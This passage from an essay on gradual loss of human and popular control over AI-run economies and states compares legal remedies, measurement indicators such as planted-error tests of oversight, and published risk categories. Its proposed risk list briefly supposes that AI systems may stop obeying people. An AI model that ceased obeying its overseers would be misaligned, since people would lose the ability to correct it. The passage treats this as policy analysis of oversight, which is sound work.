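Tax and competition law already deal with parts of the problem. Tax authorities can measure the AI firms' profits and collect the money for the public payment. A competition authority can investigate how many firms rely on one supplier and how quickly they could switch, then block a merger or require the supplier to make switching easier. These competition measures would protect residents from a single powerful company, but not from dependence on AI as a whole.

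Ownership law could spread shares and their voting rights among citizens. Labour law could require firms to negotiate with their staff before automating, or to keep trained people in essential services. The duty to negotiate would have to take effect while firms still have staff to negotiate with.

Kulveit and colleagues similarly suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, limit what AI systems may own, and tax AI revenues to subsidise human work in important sectors. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more such a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. For example, if the law required a person to approve every change to the hospital budget, the ministry could cheaply hire someone to approve them all without reading them.

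A supporter of the wide term could object that nobody would be responsible for the whole problem. The tax authority might report record revenue, the competition authority might find strong competition between suppliers, and labour inspectors might find good conditions for the few remaining workers. All three could be right even as voters lost their influence over these agencies. Some institution should therefore look at the country as a whole, but it needs to know what to measure.

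### Measuring control or automation

Kulveit and colleagues propose a set of indicators, but they note that it is hard to measure how well an economy or a state serves people when there is nothing outside it to compare it with. Most of the indicators measure automation, and only some measure control.

| Proposed indicator | What it mainly measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Automation | It is the same whoever owns or governs the firms |
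| Share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Delegation | It doesn't show whether people could overrule the AI |
| Amount of unsupervised AI spending | Oversight | A signature may count as supervision |
| Share of popular culture made by people | Automation | People may freely choose AI-made work |
| Complexity of legislation | Roughly, whether people can understand the law | Laws were complex before AI |
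| AI's role in courts, policy-making and security forces | Automation of the state | It doesn't show who gives the orders |
| Whether democratic mechanisms affect outcomes | Popular control | It is hard to observe |

AI's share of GDP would be close to 97% in the example country, and it would stay there even if every citizen received an equal share of the firms or the interior minister cancelled the elections. The share is also hard to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues want to count it separately from labour and capital, but a bakery's income comes from its ovens and building as well as its software, and statisticians would have to decide how much to credit to each.

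The share of corporate decisions made by AI is a closer measure of control, but it can overstate or understate how much control people have. One board might let AI make 95% of its major decisions, but set clear limits, study the results and replace the system when it disapproves. Another might sign every decision itself without reading any of them. The second board would score better on this indicator, although it has less control.

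An inspector could learn more by planting errors in the recommendations and counting how many the board catches. She could also ask the board to change the firm's direction, for example by buying from local farms, and see whether the firm does so and what else changes. These tests measure whether people can exercise control, even if they seldom need to.

Automation is much easier to measure than human control, as *The Agentic Economy* (2026) illustrates. It studies whether economic activity is passing from people to machines, using figures on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, computing's energy demand and changes in the labour market. These measures are reasonable for that purpose. They would not show a government whether its citizens could still change the result, but they can serve as an early warning. A rapid fall in the labour share, for instance, would suggest that workers had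 limited time left to bargain for protections.

The last indicator in the table matters most for popular control. A researcher could list the laws that parliament passed against the wishes of the AI firms, and check how many had their intended effect within two years. If 18 of 20 did so in one decade and 8 of 20 in the next, control would probably have weakened. But parliament might give up on laws it expects investors to punish. If it then passed only two such laws and both worked, the success rate would be 100%. The researcher would therefore also need to compare what voters wanted with what parliament attempted.

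### Other names for the problem

Some classifications of AI risk treat gradual change as seriously as sudden disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

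In Kasirzadeh's main example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and few new ones have replaced them. Manipulation, cyberattacks, engineered diseases and mass surveillance weaken society at the same time.

Accumulative risk fits the example country if the country has no fallback, since a fault in the power grid could then cause a collapse. It doesn't fit if the country has food reserves and trained crews but its voters have lost their influence. People there might live comfortably for centuries without a collapse and still be unable to change anything important. Accumulative risk also includes so many other dangers that a government couldn't use the category to decide which of them to address.

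Sienicki and Sienicki's category of permanent human disempowerment fits better. It applies when people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it, even if they are numerous and prosperous. They say that dependence need not lead to this. They measure human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but note that the measure does not specify how that influence is distributed. A country ruled by one family might therefore score well even if most of its residents had no say.

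For the residents, "loss of popular control" is more precise, because it specifies whose control is at stake. A government could use it alongside the narrower terms and keep three separate entries in its list of national risks:

- AI systems may stop obeying people. Developers would test for this before selling a model, and withdraw any model that failed.
- People may stop supervising systems that obey. The firms and ministries that operate the systems would plant errors, hold drills and train staff who did badly.
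- Citizens may become unable to correct their government or economy. An independent commission would check whether laws and elections still had their intended effects, and parliament would have to respond in public.

The government couldn't claim that its citizens were in control just because developers had passed every test under the first entry, since those tests would show only that the machines followed instructions. This answers the best argument for using the term broadly without asking a developer to assess a whole society.

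The third entry would be the easiest to neglect because no company's sales would depend on the commission's work, whereas a developer has to pass its tests before it can sell a model. Ministers would also have to fund the commission, and some might not want to know whether voters could still remove them from office.
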